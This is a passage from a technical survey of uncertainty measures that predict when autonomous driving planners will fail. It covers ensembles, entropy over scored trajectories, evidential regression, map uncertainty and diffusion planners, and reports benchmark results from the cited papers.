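$$u(y) = \text{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y \mid o)\big]$$

To choose a plan, the worst-case version of RIP takes the lowest score that any member gives each candidate and looks for the candidate whose lowest score is best:

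$$y^* = \arg\max_y \Big[\min_k \log q_k(y \mid o) + \log p(\mathcal{G} \mid y)\Big]$$

The term $\log p(\mathcal{G} \mid y)$ rewards plans that end near the goal $\mathcal{G}$. Another version replaces the minimum with the average over members. In an invented example with two ways of entering a roundabout that lead equally close to the goal, the two rules choose differently:

| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
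|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast entry | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
| Slow entry | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

Averaging ranks the fast entry higher, and so would a planner that used only member 1. The worst-case rule ranks the slow entry higher because member 3 scores the fast one as very unlike expert driving.

In the example, the slow entry has a variance of 0 even though every member scores it as fairly implausible. If the car computes the variance only for its chosen plan, and that plan is a cautious one, it can miss the disagreement about the alternatives, which is a sign that the scene is unfamiliar.

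RIP plans by gradient-based search, repeatedly adjusting a trajectory to improve its score. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from a fixed library of 64 trajectories, which was 20 times faster. This worked as well as gradient-based search in familiar scenes but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, presumably because a library built from familiar driving lacks the paths that new road shapes require.

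### The CARNOVEL tests

Filos and colleagues created the CARNOVEL benchmark in the CARLA simulator to test planners on roads unlike their training data. The planners learned from CARLA's autopilot in one town, then drove in four kinds of new scene. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination without an infraction. The comparison included a single network of the same kind and an optimistic version of RIP that uses the highest score from any member:

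| Success rate | Single network | RIP, best case | RIP, average | RIP, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 74% | 69% | 84% | 87% |
| Busy town | 47% | 51% | 65% | 63% |
| Hills | 70% | 75% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 6% | 38% | 42% |

The optimistic version uses the same ensemble but performed about as well as a single network, and worse at roundabouts. This suggests the benefit came from avoiding plans that some members scored poorly, not just from having several networks. The results are noisy, with standard errors of up to 23 percentage points, although the average and worst-case versions beat the single network in all four settings.

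Choosing plans cautiously can't produce a good plan if no model in the ensemble gives a good plan a high score. RIP still failed in more than half of its roundabout drives, where an alarm would be more useful than a robust choice of plan.

The evidence for the alarm is more limited. For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the uncertainty score four seconds before the crash. They found that RIP's variance was useful for detecting crashes but the single network's negative log-likelihood was not. They show this in a plot but give no AUROC, so the result is hard to compare with those of later monitors.

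An adaptive version, AdaRIP, queries an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold on validation data to keep missed failures at a chosen level. The car follows the expert's trajectory and stores it, then uses it to update the ensemble. With CARLA's autopilot as the expert, success rates on the hardest tasks rose as the number of demonstrations grew. But Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new situation worsens performance in old ones. The test also assumes that an expert can take over whenever queried.

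RIP's driving results are now mainly of historical interest. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested a planner without an ensemble on the same benchmark. The planner predicts several possible goals, then uses a model of the car's motion to plan a drivable path to each. It succeeded in 80% of roundabout drives, compared with 42% for worst-case RIP, and did better on hills and in the busy town. It was slightly worse on abnormal turns, at 83% against 87%. At roundabouts, building knowledge of road geometry and vehicle motion into the planner seems to have helped more than choosing cautiously among networks without that knowledge.

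Results on real driving data are also mixed. Malinin and colleagues tested versions of RIP, each a group of five networks, on the Shifts data. Using five networks instead of one reduced the area under the retention curve from 12.9 to 10.6 for a simpler kind of network, but increased it from 14.3 to 15.2 for the kind that Filos and colleagues had used. Neither ensemble could tell new conditions from familiar ones, and Malinin and colleagues suggest this may be because data uncertainty was high in all conditions.

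This is weaker evidence against disagreement as a measure of uncertainty than it seems. Malinin and colleagues also report uncertainty scores for single networks, so their scores can't measure only disagreement between networks. Their networks also received maps and lists of road users instead of raw sensor data, and a street in Tel Aviv may look much like one in Moscow in that form.

### Dropout against ensembles as failure predictors

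Grewal, Tonella and Stocco compared the two methods directly in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). They used DAVE-2, a small NVIDIA network that turns a camera image into a steering command, in a lane-keeping simulator. The car left the track 265 times in the test drives. Some of these failures happened in rain, fog, snow or darkness, with networks trained only in sunny weather. Others happened in sunny weather, with networks that researchers had deliberately made faulty.

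Grewal and colleagues set alarm thresholds from uncertainty scores in normal driving, then checked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. The averages over all the tests were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 13.6 ms |
| Dropout, 128 passes | 36% | 88% | 46.9 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 17.7 ms |

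Dropout caught nearly as many failures as the ensembles but raised far more false alarms, and extra runs did not help. The ensemble of five was also faster than dropout, because it needed only five runs per image instead of 32 or more. Its recall was 100% one second before a failure and 84% three seconds before.

These figures probably overstate the performance of both methods, because each used the threshold that worked best for it in these tests. Precision would also be much lower on ordinary roads, where failures are rare.

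The drives also came from existing datasets, recorded while other copies of DAVE-2 were driving. Grewal and colleagues' networks therefore predicted another network's failures from its camera images. In the drives with faulty networks, the alarm may have reacted to an unusual view as the car drifted towards the edge. Such a reaction is useful in lane keeping, where drifting precedes failure, but the results are weaker evidence that the alarm would detect a planner about to pull out in front of oncoming traffic from an ordinary position.

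Aich and colleagues found that, with a full planner, separately trained networks also worked better than dropout as the source of weights in their offline metric. Xiong and colleagues include ensembles among the baselines for RiskMonitor, a second network trained to predict collisions.

### The cost per frame and cheaper variants

An ensemble of $M$ full planners needs about $M$ times the computation of one, plus memory for all the weights. Grewal and colleagues could run five networks in 2.5 ms on an ordinary processor because each took up only 4.7 MB. Modern planners need much more computation. Wintel, Høeg and colleagues measured 30 ms per frame for the planner TransFuser++ on a high-end graphics card in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). Running five of these planners one after another would take 150 ms, too long for a car that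 replans every 100 ms, and running them in parallel would require more hardware. *Mimir* (2025), which presents a diffusion-based planner, cites the need to train and deploy several models as a drawback of ensemble planning.

The compute needed to train several models is an obstacle even in research. Xiong and colleagues had enough compute to train five-member ensembles for only two of their planners, and for those they retrained only the parts updated in the second training stage.

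EnDfuser, a system by Wintel and colleagues, draws 128 trajectories from one diffusion planner by starting from different noise. The "ensemble" in the paper's title therefore does not refer to several trained models. Sampling takes about 34 ms per frame, since the samples share the work of processing the images and lidar data. Because the samples all come from one set of weights, their spread shows which manoeuvres are possible under that network's learned distribution. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that variance alone can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

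An intermediate option is to duplicate only part of the system:

- Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles*, used several networks to predict other road users' paths at an unprotected left turn. A conventional planner rejects any candidate trajectory that would collide according to at least one of the networks, then minimises the worst-case cost. With ten networks, it ran ten times a second on a 2017 graphics card.
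- *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses several output heads on a shared encoder, the part of the network that processes the input. The encoder runs only once per frame.
- BayesDiff, a method for diffusion models, estimates uncertainty about the weights of the last layer only. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, found that it severely underestimates epistemic uncertainty in robot manipulation.

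These savings come with a risk that all the heads make the same mistake. If the shared encoder misses a pedestrian, every head works from the same incomplete description of the scene, and the heads may agree on a plan that hits that pedestrian. A small ensemble of complete models avoids this particular problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) uses such an ensemble for robot manipulation and measures disagreement within the process that generates the actions.

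### When all the members are wrong together

Separate training doesn't guarantee separate mistakes. Suppose each of $M$ members has a typical squared error of $\sigma^2$, the errors average out to zero over many scenes, and the correlation between any two members' errors is $\rho$. The expected squared error of the average prediction and the expected disagreement are then

$$\text{error} = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{disagreement} = \sigma^2(1-\rho)\Big(1-\frac{1}{M}\Big)$$

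When five members each have a typical error of $\sigma$ = 2 m and their errors are uncorrelated, their average prediction is typically off by 0.9 m and their disagreement is 1.8 m. With a correlation of 0.9, the average prediction is typically off by 1.9 m but the disagreement is only 0.6 m, so the ensemble looks more certain even though it is less accurate. *Hierarchical Pruning of Deep Ensembles with Focal Diversity* (2023) treats uncorrelated errors as the ideal for an ensemble and perfectly correlated errors as the worst case.

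Planners trained separately can still make the same mistakes. They all receive the same sensor data, so glare that hides a truck from the camera hides it from every planner. They also share a training objective, so they can all learn the same bad average at a left turn, such as stopping halfway across. More examples of the same turn would only bring them closer to that average. Their disagreement would be low, which is correct if it measures a lack of data, but the plan would still be dangerous.

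Designers usually respond by making the members more varied. Filos and colleagues' algorithm gives each member different starting weights and its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the demonstrations with repeats allowed. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the demonstrations, so a rare scene may influence only some members.

Grewal and colleagues' results show that an ensemble can flag many failures even when its members differ only in starting weights and data order. Adding more members of the same kind did not help, however. Average recall was 94% with either five or 50 members, and in moderately bad weather both ensembles caught 70% of failures three seconds in advance. The images may not yet have contained any sign of the remaining failures, or the networks may have shared a blind spot.

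Engineers can also add a term to the training loss that rewards disagreement, but *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that such training harms image classifiers that are already accurate and confident. When ensemble members already agree on the right answer, they can differ only if some become wrong or less sure of it. In a planner, this would probably worsen driving in ordinary scenes and cause more false alarms.

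Varying the architecture, sensors or training objective would address more of the shared causes than varying the initial random weights does, but it would cost more to develop. A bootstrap sample can't add a kind of scene that nobody recorded. The members may diverge in such a scene, as the two networks did at the 90° bend, but networks of the same design may also extrapolate in the same way. If both had levelled off at 30°, they would have agreed on taking the bend at 35 km/h.

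## Uncertainty in the planner's own scores and predicted distributions

An ensemble needs several networks, but a single planner can also indicate its own uncertainty, with almost no extra computation, if it outputs more than a trajectory. A scoring planner grades thousands of trajectories to choose one, and the pattern of scores shows whether one stands out clearly from the rest. Other networks output a spread with each position, which estimates how far off that position may be.

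### Why plain entropy misleads

Hydra-MDP scores 8,192 fixed trajectories, and *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) trains on 16,384. Sets this dense contain many nearly identical trajectories.

Entropy can be a misleading measure of a planner's uncertainty when many of its candidate trajectories are nearly identical. Dividing each score by the total gives shares that add up to 1, and entropy is low when one trajectory has nearly the whole share. Near-duplicates raise the entropy by splitting that share between them. If 1,000 almost identical trajectories lead straight ahead and have equal shares, the entropy is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If there are only two trajectories, one swerving left and one swerving right, and each has half the share, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is about a tenth as high even though the planner's uncertainty about where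 to drive is greater.

### Cluster Entropy step by step

Sima and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping trajectories by direction before computing the entropy. They designed the resulting measure, Cluster Entropy, as a quantity to minimise by updating the planner during the drive, but it can also trigger an alarm. The steps are:

1. Draw 100 candidates at random from the 8,192 trajectories, favouring those that score well on average.
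2. Pick five of the candidates as anchors. The two that end furthest to each side are "sharp left" and "sharp right". The two that end closest to half those distances are "slight left" and "slight right". The one with the smallest sideways offset is "forward".
3. Assign every candidate to the nearest anchor, which gives five clusters.
4. Add up the planner's scores in each cluster to get a total $S_a$.
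5. Divide each total by the sum of all five to get the shares $q_a$.
6. Compute the entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_{a=1}^{5} q_a \ln q_a, \qquad q_a = \frac{S_a}{\sum_{b=1}^{5} S_b}$$

The highest possible value is ln 5, about 1.61, when all five directions have equal shares. Sima and colleagues raise an alarm above half of that, or 0.8. Two invented cases fall on either side of the threshold:

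| | Sharp left | Slight left | Forward | Slight right | Sharp right | Entropy | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favourite | 5% | 5% | 80% | 5% | 5% | 0.78 | no |
| Two favourites | 2% | 45% | 45% | 6% | 2% | 1.04 | yes |

At a roundabout in Sima and colleagues' tests, Hydra-MDP chose a "slight left" trajectory that would have taken the car into oncoming traffic. That trajectory had the highest score, but the others in its cluster scored poorly on average. An isolated high score adds little to its cluster's total, so the entropy can be high even though the planner has a single top choice.

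Adding up scores makes a cluster's total depend partly on how many candidates it contains. If 60 of the 100 candidates are in the forward cluster and ten are in each of the others, the entropy is 1.23 when all candidates score the same, even though the scores then favor no candidate. The clusters also reflect direction much more than speed. Braking for a pedestrian and driving on may both count as "forward", in which case a planner that scores the two about equally can have low Cluster Entropy.

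### How many failures it finds

Sima and colleagues compared Cluster Entropy with three other scores on NAVSIM frames. Full Entropy uses the shares of all 100 candidates without clustering them. Semantic Entropy clusters candidates by their predicted subscores, such as collision and progress, rather than by shape. The KL divergence score measures how much the planner's five subscores differ on which trajectories are good.

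Cluster Entropy is the detector for which only about one alarm in three was real. The same calculation, from recall, accuracy and the base rate of 15.6%, gives the last two columns for the other scores:

| Score | Failures caught | Accuracy | Successes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 41.3% | 68.3% | 27% | 22% |
| Full Entropy | 61.7% | 70.4% | 28% | 29% |
| Semantic Entropy | 62.5% | 72.2% | 26% | 31% |
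| Cluster Entropy | 62.8% | 73.6% | 24% | 32% |
| Never raise an alarm | 0% | 84.4% | 0% | – |

A Cluster Entropy alarm roughly doubles the probability of failure, from 15.6% to 32%. The alarm is informative but too weak to justify handing over control every time.

The differences between the three entropy scores may be partly noise. Merging options cannot increase entropy, so with the same candidates and threshold, Full Entropy would flag every frame that Cluster Entropy flags. Both used a threshold of 0.8, yet Full Entropy caught slightly fewer failures, so something else must have differed between the tests, perhaps the random draw of candidates. Sima and colleagues also give no result for entropy over all 8,192 trajectories, so we can't tell how much drawing candidates helps.

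Semantic Entropy was tested at five thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 raised recall from 62.5% to 75.2%, but increased the share of successes flagged from 26% to 41%. Joining the five points with straight lines gives an AUROC of roughly 69%, which is clearly better than chance but far from reliable.

### Where the candidates come from

Drawing candidates that "score well on average" requires known outcomes, so it is unclear whether Cluster Entropy works without the true future. Sima and colleagues say in their main text that they weight the candidates by average expert scores on the test set, but in their supplement they say they use the average PDM score on NAVSIM's training split.

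If the supplement is right, engineers can compute the weights once before deployment, and the car needs only the planner's own scores while driving. If the main text is right, the outcomes of the test frames influenced the choice of candidates, and the reported results may be slightly too good. This effect would be small, since each weight is an average over some 12,000 frames and contains almost no information about any single frame. Either way, a deployed car could use weights from training data, so the method doesn't need the future of the scene it is evaluating.

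Recorded futures still affect the scores indirectly, because the algorithm that graded trajectories during Hydra-MDP's training used them. The entropy reflects only what the planner learned from that algorithm and can recognise in the current sensor data.

### Predicting a spread for each waypoint

A planner that outputs a single trajectory can have an extra output, or head, that predicts a spread for each waypoint, which is a planned position at one time step. The usual choices are a Gaussian distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. For a recorded coordinate $p$ and a prediction $\mu$, the negative log-likelihood of a Laplace distribution with scale $b$ is

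$$\mathcal{L} = \ln(2b) + \frac{|p-\mu|}{b}$$

A larger $b$ reduces the penalty for a miss but increases the logarithm. The loss is lowest when $b$ equals the average absolute error across scenes that the network can't distinguish. Suppose the errors in three such scenes are 0.2 m, 0.4 m and 0.9 m. The best Laplace scale $b$ is 0.5 m, and the best Gaussian $\sigma$, the root mean square error, is 0.58 m. If the largest error were 3 m instead, $b$ would rise to 1.2 m, and $\sigma$ would rise more, to 1.75 m, because squaring gives outliers more weight.

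*UniUncer* (Gao, Wang et al., 2026) points out that training with absolute error amounts to assuming a Laplace distribution with a fixed scale $b$. Many driving networks are trained this way, so engineers can convert them to predict $b$ by adding an output for it and changing the loss.

Some designs predict one uncertainty scale for the whole plan. The driving planner in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) uses a single Laplace scale for all time steps and both coordinates. The head that predicts it also receives summaries of camera and lidar uncertainty, so a blocked lidar can raise the scale immediately. But a single scale can't represent how errors grow over the planning horizon. If typical errors are 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6 m at successive seconds, the best shared scale is 0.75 m, which is far too wide for the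 first second and too narrow for the last.

A network can predict a spread without knowing the outcome, but it learns to do so from its errors on training data. In an unfamiliar scene, the spread is therefore as much an extrapolation as the trajectory. Overfitting also makes the spread too small for new scenes, because a network that has nearly memorised its training examples learns the spread from small errors.

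### Evidential regression

Evidential regression runs one network once and aims to separate noise in the data from a lack of knowledge. An evidential head predicts a distribution over the mean and variance that an ordinary Gaussian head would predict directly. The width of that distribution is supposed to show how much evidence supports those values.

Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *ELLIPSE*, used this approach to guide a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, up staircases by lidar. Their network predicts five waypoints half a metre apart. For each one it outputs four quantities:

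- $\hat\mu$, the predicted position
- $\Psi$, a 2×2 matrix that sets the size and shape of the spread
- $\kappa$, roughly how many observations' worth of evidence supports the position
- $\nu$, a similar measure of the evidence for the spread.

Averaging over all the means and variances that these quantities allow gives a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian:

$$p(w) = t_{\nu-1}\!\left(\hat\mu,\; \frac{1}{\nu-1}\cdot\frac{1+\kappa}{\kappa}\,\Psi\right)$$

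Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded waypoint $w$ under this distribution. The expected noise around the mean, $\Psi/(\nu-3)$, serves as the aleatoric uncertainty. Dividing it by $\kappa$ gives the epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty about the mean itself.

The formula reveals a weakness in this split. The loss depends on $\kappa$ and $\Psi$ only through the product $\frac{1+\kappa}{\kappa}\Psi$, so different pairs can fit the data equally well. Take $\nu = 11$ and a round distribution, so that one number describes $\Psi$:

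| $\kappa$ | $\Psi$ (m²) | Student-t scale (m²) | Aleatoric variance (m²) | Epistemic variance (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Both rows give the same Student-t distribution, and therefore the same likelihood and loss for any recorded waypoint, but their epistemic variances differ by a factor of 2.5. Dong and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the combined distribution for calibration and motion planning instead of relying on the split.

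*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) concludes that the method is a heuristic, not an exact measure of uncertainty. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) analyses classifiers that predict distributions over probabilities. It proves that the losses it examines reward a network for expressing more or less confidence than it should, and that the resulting uncertainty need not shrink as the data grow.

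*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) traces the difficulty of estimating epistemic uncertainty to the training data. Each example contains one outcome, such as the path one driver took. Many outcomes can show how often drivers take each path, but not how uncertain a learner should be about those frequencies. That depends on the learner's assumptions before seeing the data, called the prior in Bayesian statistics.

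A score can be a useful alarm without being exact, as long as it is higher for bad plans. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) describes evidential measures of epistemic uncertainty as relative, not absolute, which would be enough for ranking plans. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), on predicting clicks in search results, likewise treats evidential learning as a practical proxy. But *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) finds that the training signal disappears for examples where the network has no evidence, so the network can't learn from the examples it is most uncertain about.

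In their supplement, Sima and colleagues tested whether an evidential score ranks a planner's failures as more uncertain than its successes, and it did not. They added evidential heads to the planner TransFuser, which failed in 24.1% of frames. At the lowest threshold, the score flagged 47% of failures, but the published accuracy implies that it also flagged 69% of successes. It flagged successes more often than failures at all five thresholds, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 41%, worse than chance. One implementation on one planner doesn't rule out evidential scores in general, but the result shows why engineers need to test a score's ranking before relying on it.

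Dong and colleagues' results also show that the planner's performance depends strongly on its training data. They trained the network on 21 staircases and tested it on four others. To prepare it for small deviations from the demonstrated path, they generated eight extra lidar views of each training example, from positions up to 20 cm to the side and headings up to 30° off. Each view came with waypoints leading back to the path. People intervened once over the four test staircases when the network was trained with these views, and eight times when it was trained without them. The robot did not use its uncertainty estimates in this test, so the improvement came from better waypoints.

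The extra views also improved the uncertainty estimates. After recalibrating the estimates on separate staircases, Dong and colleagues drew an ellipse around each predicted waypoint, meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. During deployment, the ellipses contained it 84–92% of the time for the network trained with extra views, but only 49–73% for the network trained and calibrated without them. The network without extra views also steered the robot into a handrail while predicting low uncertainty for its waypoints, even with a motion planner designed to give uncertain waypoints less weight. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted uncertainty may not rise in unfamiliar situations, because the network learned it from errors in familiar ones.

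### Feeding map and perception uncertainty into the planner

Many planners build a map of the road from camera images and detect other road users before they plan. If the map is wrong, the plan may be too. Several systems therefore estimate the uncertainty in the map or the detected objects and pass it to the planner, which can then, for example, keep away from a kerb whose position is uncertain.

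*UncAD* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2025) predicts a Laplace distribution for each point on the map. The planning network receives the scale of each distribution, a measure of the point's uncertainty, as extra input. A final step discards candidate trajectories that pass too close to an uncertain road boundary or are likely to cause a collision. On nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, adding UncAD to the existing planner VAD reduced the collision rate from 0.23% to 0.17% and the share of planned positions with part of the car off the road from 1.39% to 0.80%.

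Yang and colleagues' step-by-step results suggest that map uncertainty helped mainly with staying on the road:

| System | Collisions | Off the road |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.23% | 1.39% |
| + map uncertainty | 0.25% | 1.01% |
| + uncertainty-guided planning with several candidates | 0.19% | 1.06% |
| + discarding candidates near uncertain boundaries or likely to collide | 0.17% | 0.80% |

Map uncertainty alone did not reduce collisions. Most of the reduction came with the step that also gave the planner several candidates to choose from. Having those candidates might have helped even without uncertainty estimates.

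Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, argue that uncertainty about individual boundary points is least reliable where the map itself is wrong. Their system divides the area around the car into a fine grid and estimates for each cell whether the car can drive there. It predicts a mean and a spread for the raw class scores, draws several samples, and averages them into a probability $\bar p$ that the cell is drivable. It then computes a safety score:

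$$S = \bar p\,(1-H) + 0.5\,H$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of $\bar p$ in bits. A cell with $\bar p = 0.9$ has an entropy of 0.47 and a safety score of 0.71, while a cell with $\bar p = 0.5$ keeps a score of 0.5. Each trajectory gets the lowest score along its path, so one uncertain cell can lower the score of the whole trajectory.

Because $H$ depends only on $\bar p$, the formula pulls doubtful cells towards 0.5 but never changes their order. The predicted spread affects $\bar p$ earlier, when the samples are averaged. If the spread is wide, "drivable" is the more likely label in some samples but not in others, which moves $\bar p$ towards 0.5.

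Ryu and colleagues separated the effect of the grid map from that of its uncertainty on a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes, using an extended PDM score that also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. Their camera-based planner scored 59.7 without the map. Adding the map raised the score by 6.9 points to 66.6, and adding the map's uncertainty raised it by another 2.6 points to 69.2. Adding uncertainty about boundary points instead gave no improvement, with a score of 59.0.

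UniUncer also predicts Laplace scales for the corners and centres of other road users. It has a gate that uses current uncertainty to decide how much weight to give past information, such as the car's earlier speeds. On a hard NAVSIM test with partly synthetic scenes, uncertainty about road users raised the extended score from 25.9 to 26.7, and adding the gate raised it to 28.7. Gao and colleagues also report results on nuScenes with the planner SparseDrive:

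| System | Average distance from recorded path | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.61 m | 0.08% |
| + map uncertainty only | 0.61 m | 0.08% |
| + road-user uncertainty only | 0.57 m | 0.11% |
| + both | 0.56 m | 0.09% |
| + both and the gate | 0.57 m | 0.07% |

Using uncertainty estimates for road users brought the plans closer to the recorded path but increased collisions. Only the version with the gate had fewer collisions than the original. Gao and colleagues did not test the gate without uncertainty estimates, so the gate alone may account for much of the benefit. The collision rates are also so low that differences of 0.01 percentage points may be due to chance.

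Shah and colleagues tested two learned forecasters in closed loop. The better one can use the probabilities that a detector assigns to each object's class, such as 70% cyclist and 30% pedestrian. On data that included these probabilities, its best-of-five error over three seconds was 0.63 m, against 0.72 m for a similar forecaster without them. The closed-loop simulator did not provide class probabilities, so its lead there, 0.79 to 0.55, can't be due to class uncertainty in the scenes it faced.

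Shah and colleagues also tried narrower spreads. Their planner keeps the car out of an area around each road user, and this area grows with the spread. Dividing the forecaster's variances by four increased the car's progress from 0.60 to 0.70 of the human driver's, but shortened the average time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. A planner that uses spreads in this way will drive too cautiously if they are too wide, and too close to other road users if they are too narrow.

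None of the tests of these systems measured whether high map or perception uncertainty predicts a failed plan. They are evidence that a planner can sometimes drive better with uncertainty as an input, which is a different use from warning that a plan may fail.

### Confident mistakes and harmless ambiguity

The main objection to all these scores is that a network can be confident and wrong. If it doesn't detect a pedestrian, it may give every trajectory through that pedestrian a good collision score, with no rise in entropy. Ryu and colleagues show planned paths leaving the road through areas that the network confidently classed as drivable.

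In Sima and colleagues' threshold tests, Semantic Entropy missed a quarter of failures even at a threshold of 0.2. An entropy below 0.2 means that one cluster has more than 95% of the total share, so the planner's output showed almost no uncertainty in those failures. In one example, the output was so concentrated on a bad trajectory that updating the network to reduce its entropy left the choice unchanged. Lowering the threshold further would catch some of these failures, but it would also raise alarms in most ordinary scenes.

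The opposite error, a false alarm, occurs when several options are safe. At the fork with the concrete divider, a scoring planner may give both branches excellent scores. Its Cluster Entropy would be high, as in the example with two favourites, although either branch is safe. Some of the 24% of successful frames that Cluster Entropy flagged may be of this kind, but Sima and colleagues don't break down the false alarms by cause.

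A wide predicted spread at the same fork would be a better reason for an alarm. If half the human drivers in the training data end up 5 m to the left and half end up 5 m to the right, a network that predicts a single Gaussian learns a mean of 0 m and a standard deviation of 5 m. Its planned position is between the branches, on a path into the divider. The ambiguity is therefore dangerous for this network, although it is harmless for a scoring planner.

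For scoring planners, part of the problem is that dividing scores by their total discards how good the options are. Two directions with average scores of 0.95 can produce the same shares and entropy as two with average scores of 0.3, although the predicted driving quality is high in the first case and low in the second. An alarm triggered by a low predicted score for the chosen trajectory would distinguish the two cases. This alarm is also the simplest to compute, but Sima and colleagues' comparison does not include it.

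## Uncertainty in diffusion and flow-matching planners

A scoring planner scores every candidate trajectory, but a generative planner outputs only the trajectory. DiffusionDrive and EnDfuser generate plans by diffusion, and many recent robot-arm controllers use a related method called flow matching. Both methods start from random numbers and turn them into a plan in several steps. Most uncertainty scores for these planners depend on what happens during those steps or on how the plan varies with the starting numbers.

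### From noise to a trajectory

Each EnDfuser plan has eight waypoints with two coordinates each, so it is a list of 16 numbers, or one point in a 16-dimensional space. A flow-matching planner starts from a random point in such a space and moves it until it represents a sensible plan. At each position, the network outputs a velocity, which is the direction and speed of the next move. Together these velocities form a velocity field.

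In training, the algorithm takes a recorded trajectory $x_1$ and a random point $x_0$ from a Gaussian distribution, and blends them:

$$x_s = (1-s)\,x_0 + s\,x_1$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished plan). It measures progress in generating the plan and has nothing to do with driving time. The straight line from $x_0$ to $x_1$ has the constant velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which the network learns to predict from the blend $x_s$, the progress $s$ and the sensor input $o$. Lines to different recordings can pass through the same point, so the best prediction is an average:

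$$v(x,s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_1 \mid x_s = x,\, o] - x}{1-s}$$

The numerator is the distance still to cover to the expected final plan, and the denominator is the remaining share of the process.

The fork with the concrete divider shows how this works with a single number, the car's final sideways position. Half the recorded drivers end 5 m to the left and half 5 m to the right. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 m, the random start is 2 m to the left, and a perfectly trained network takes four steps:

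| Progress $s$ | Position (m to the left) | Expected final position (m) | Velocity (m per unit of $s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 4.99 | 4.65 |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 5 | 4.68 |
| 0.75 | 3.83 | 5 | 4.68 |
| 1 | 5 | | |

At the start, the position is pure noise and contains no information about the branch, so the plan moves towards the average, which is the divider. One step later, the left branch has become far more likely, and the plan turns towards it. A start 2 m to the right would have led to the right branch. This is why generative planners can handle a fork that a network with a single Gaussian output cannot. If every recorded driver had gone left, the expected position would have been 5 m throughout and the velocity would have been a constant 3.

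A diffusion model learns to estimate either the clean trajectory or the noise from a noisy trajectory, then removes part of the noise at each sampling step.

### Smooth plans without a probability

A generated plan has a probability density under the model, but computing it requires tracking how strongly the velocity field squeezes or stretches the space around the plan at every step. Römer and colleagues consider that this takes too much computation to be practical in high dimensions.

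The plan's appearance is also a poor guide to its uncertainty. Every training example is a smooth, drivable path, so the network tends to produce similar paths from almost any noise and any sensor input. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao et al., 2026) describes robot controllers that output smooth, executable-looking movements after they misinterpret the task or receive unfamiliar input, so a check for jerky motion would miss these failures.

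### Drawing many plans and measuring their spread

The most direct remedy is to generate many plans for the same scene from different noise. Wintel and colleagues computed a speed from each of EnDfuser's 128 trajectories and used the variance of these speeds as the uncertainty score. They chose speed because the route in their CARLA tests was fixed, so the planner mainly had to decide how fast to drive. Their preferred alarm threshold was a variance of 0.4, which is what results when half the plans stand still and half drive at about 1.3 m/s.

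Of the 100 most uncertain moments in one run of the Longest6 routes, 83 involved other road users, including 36 lane changes and junction crossings, and the other 17 had no visible cause. Seven of the 100 moments led to collisions, and in nine more the car drove unsafely, for example by cutting off traffic. Without the same count for ordinary moments, these figures don't show how well the variance predicts failure.

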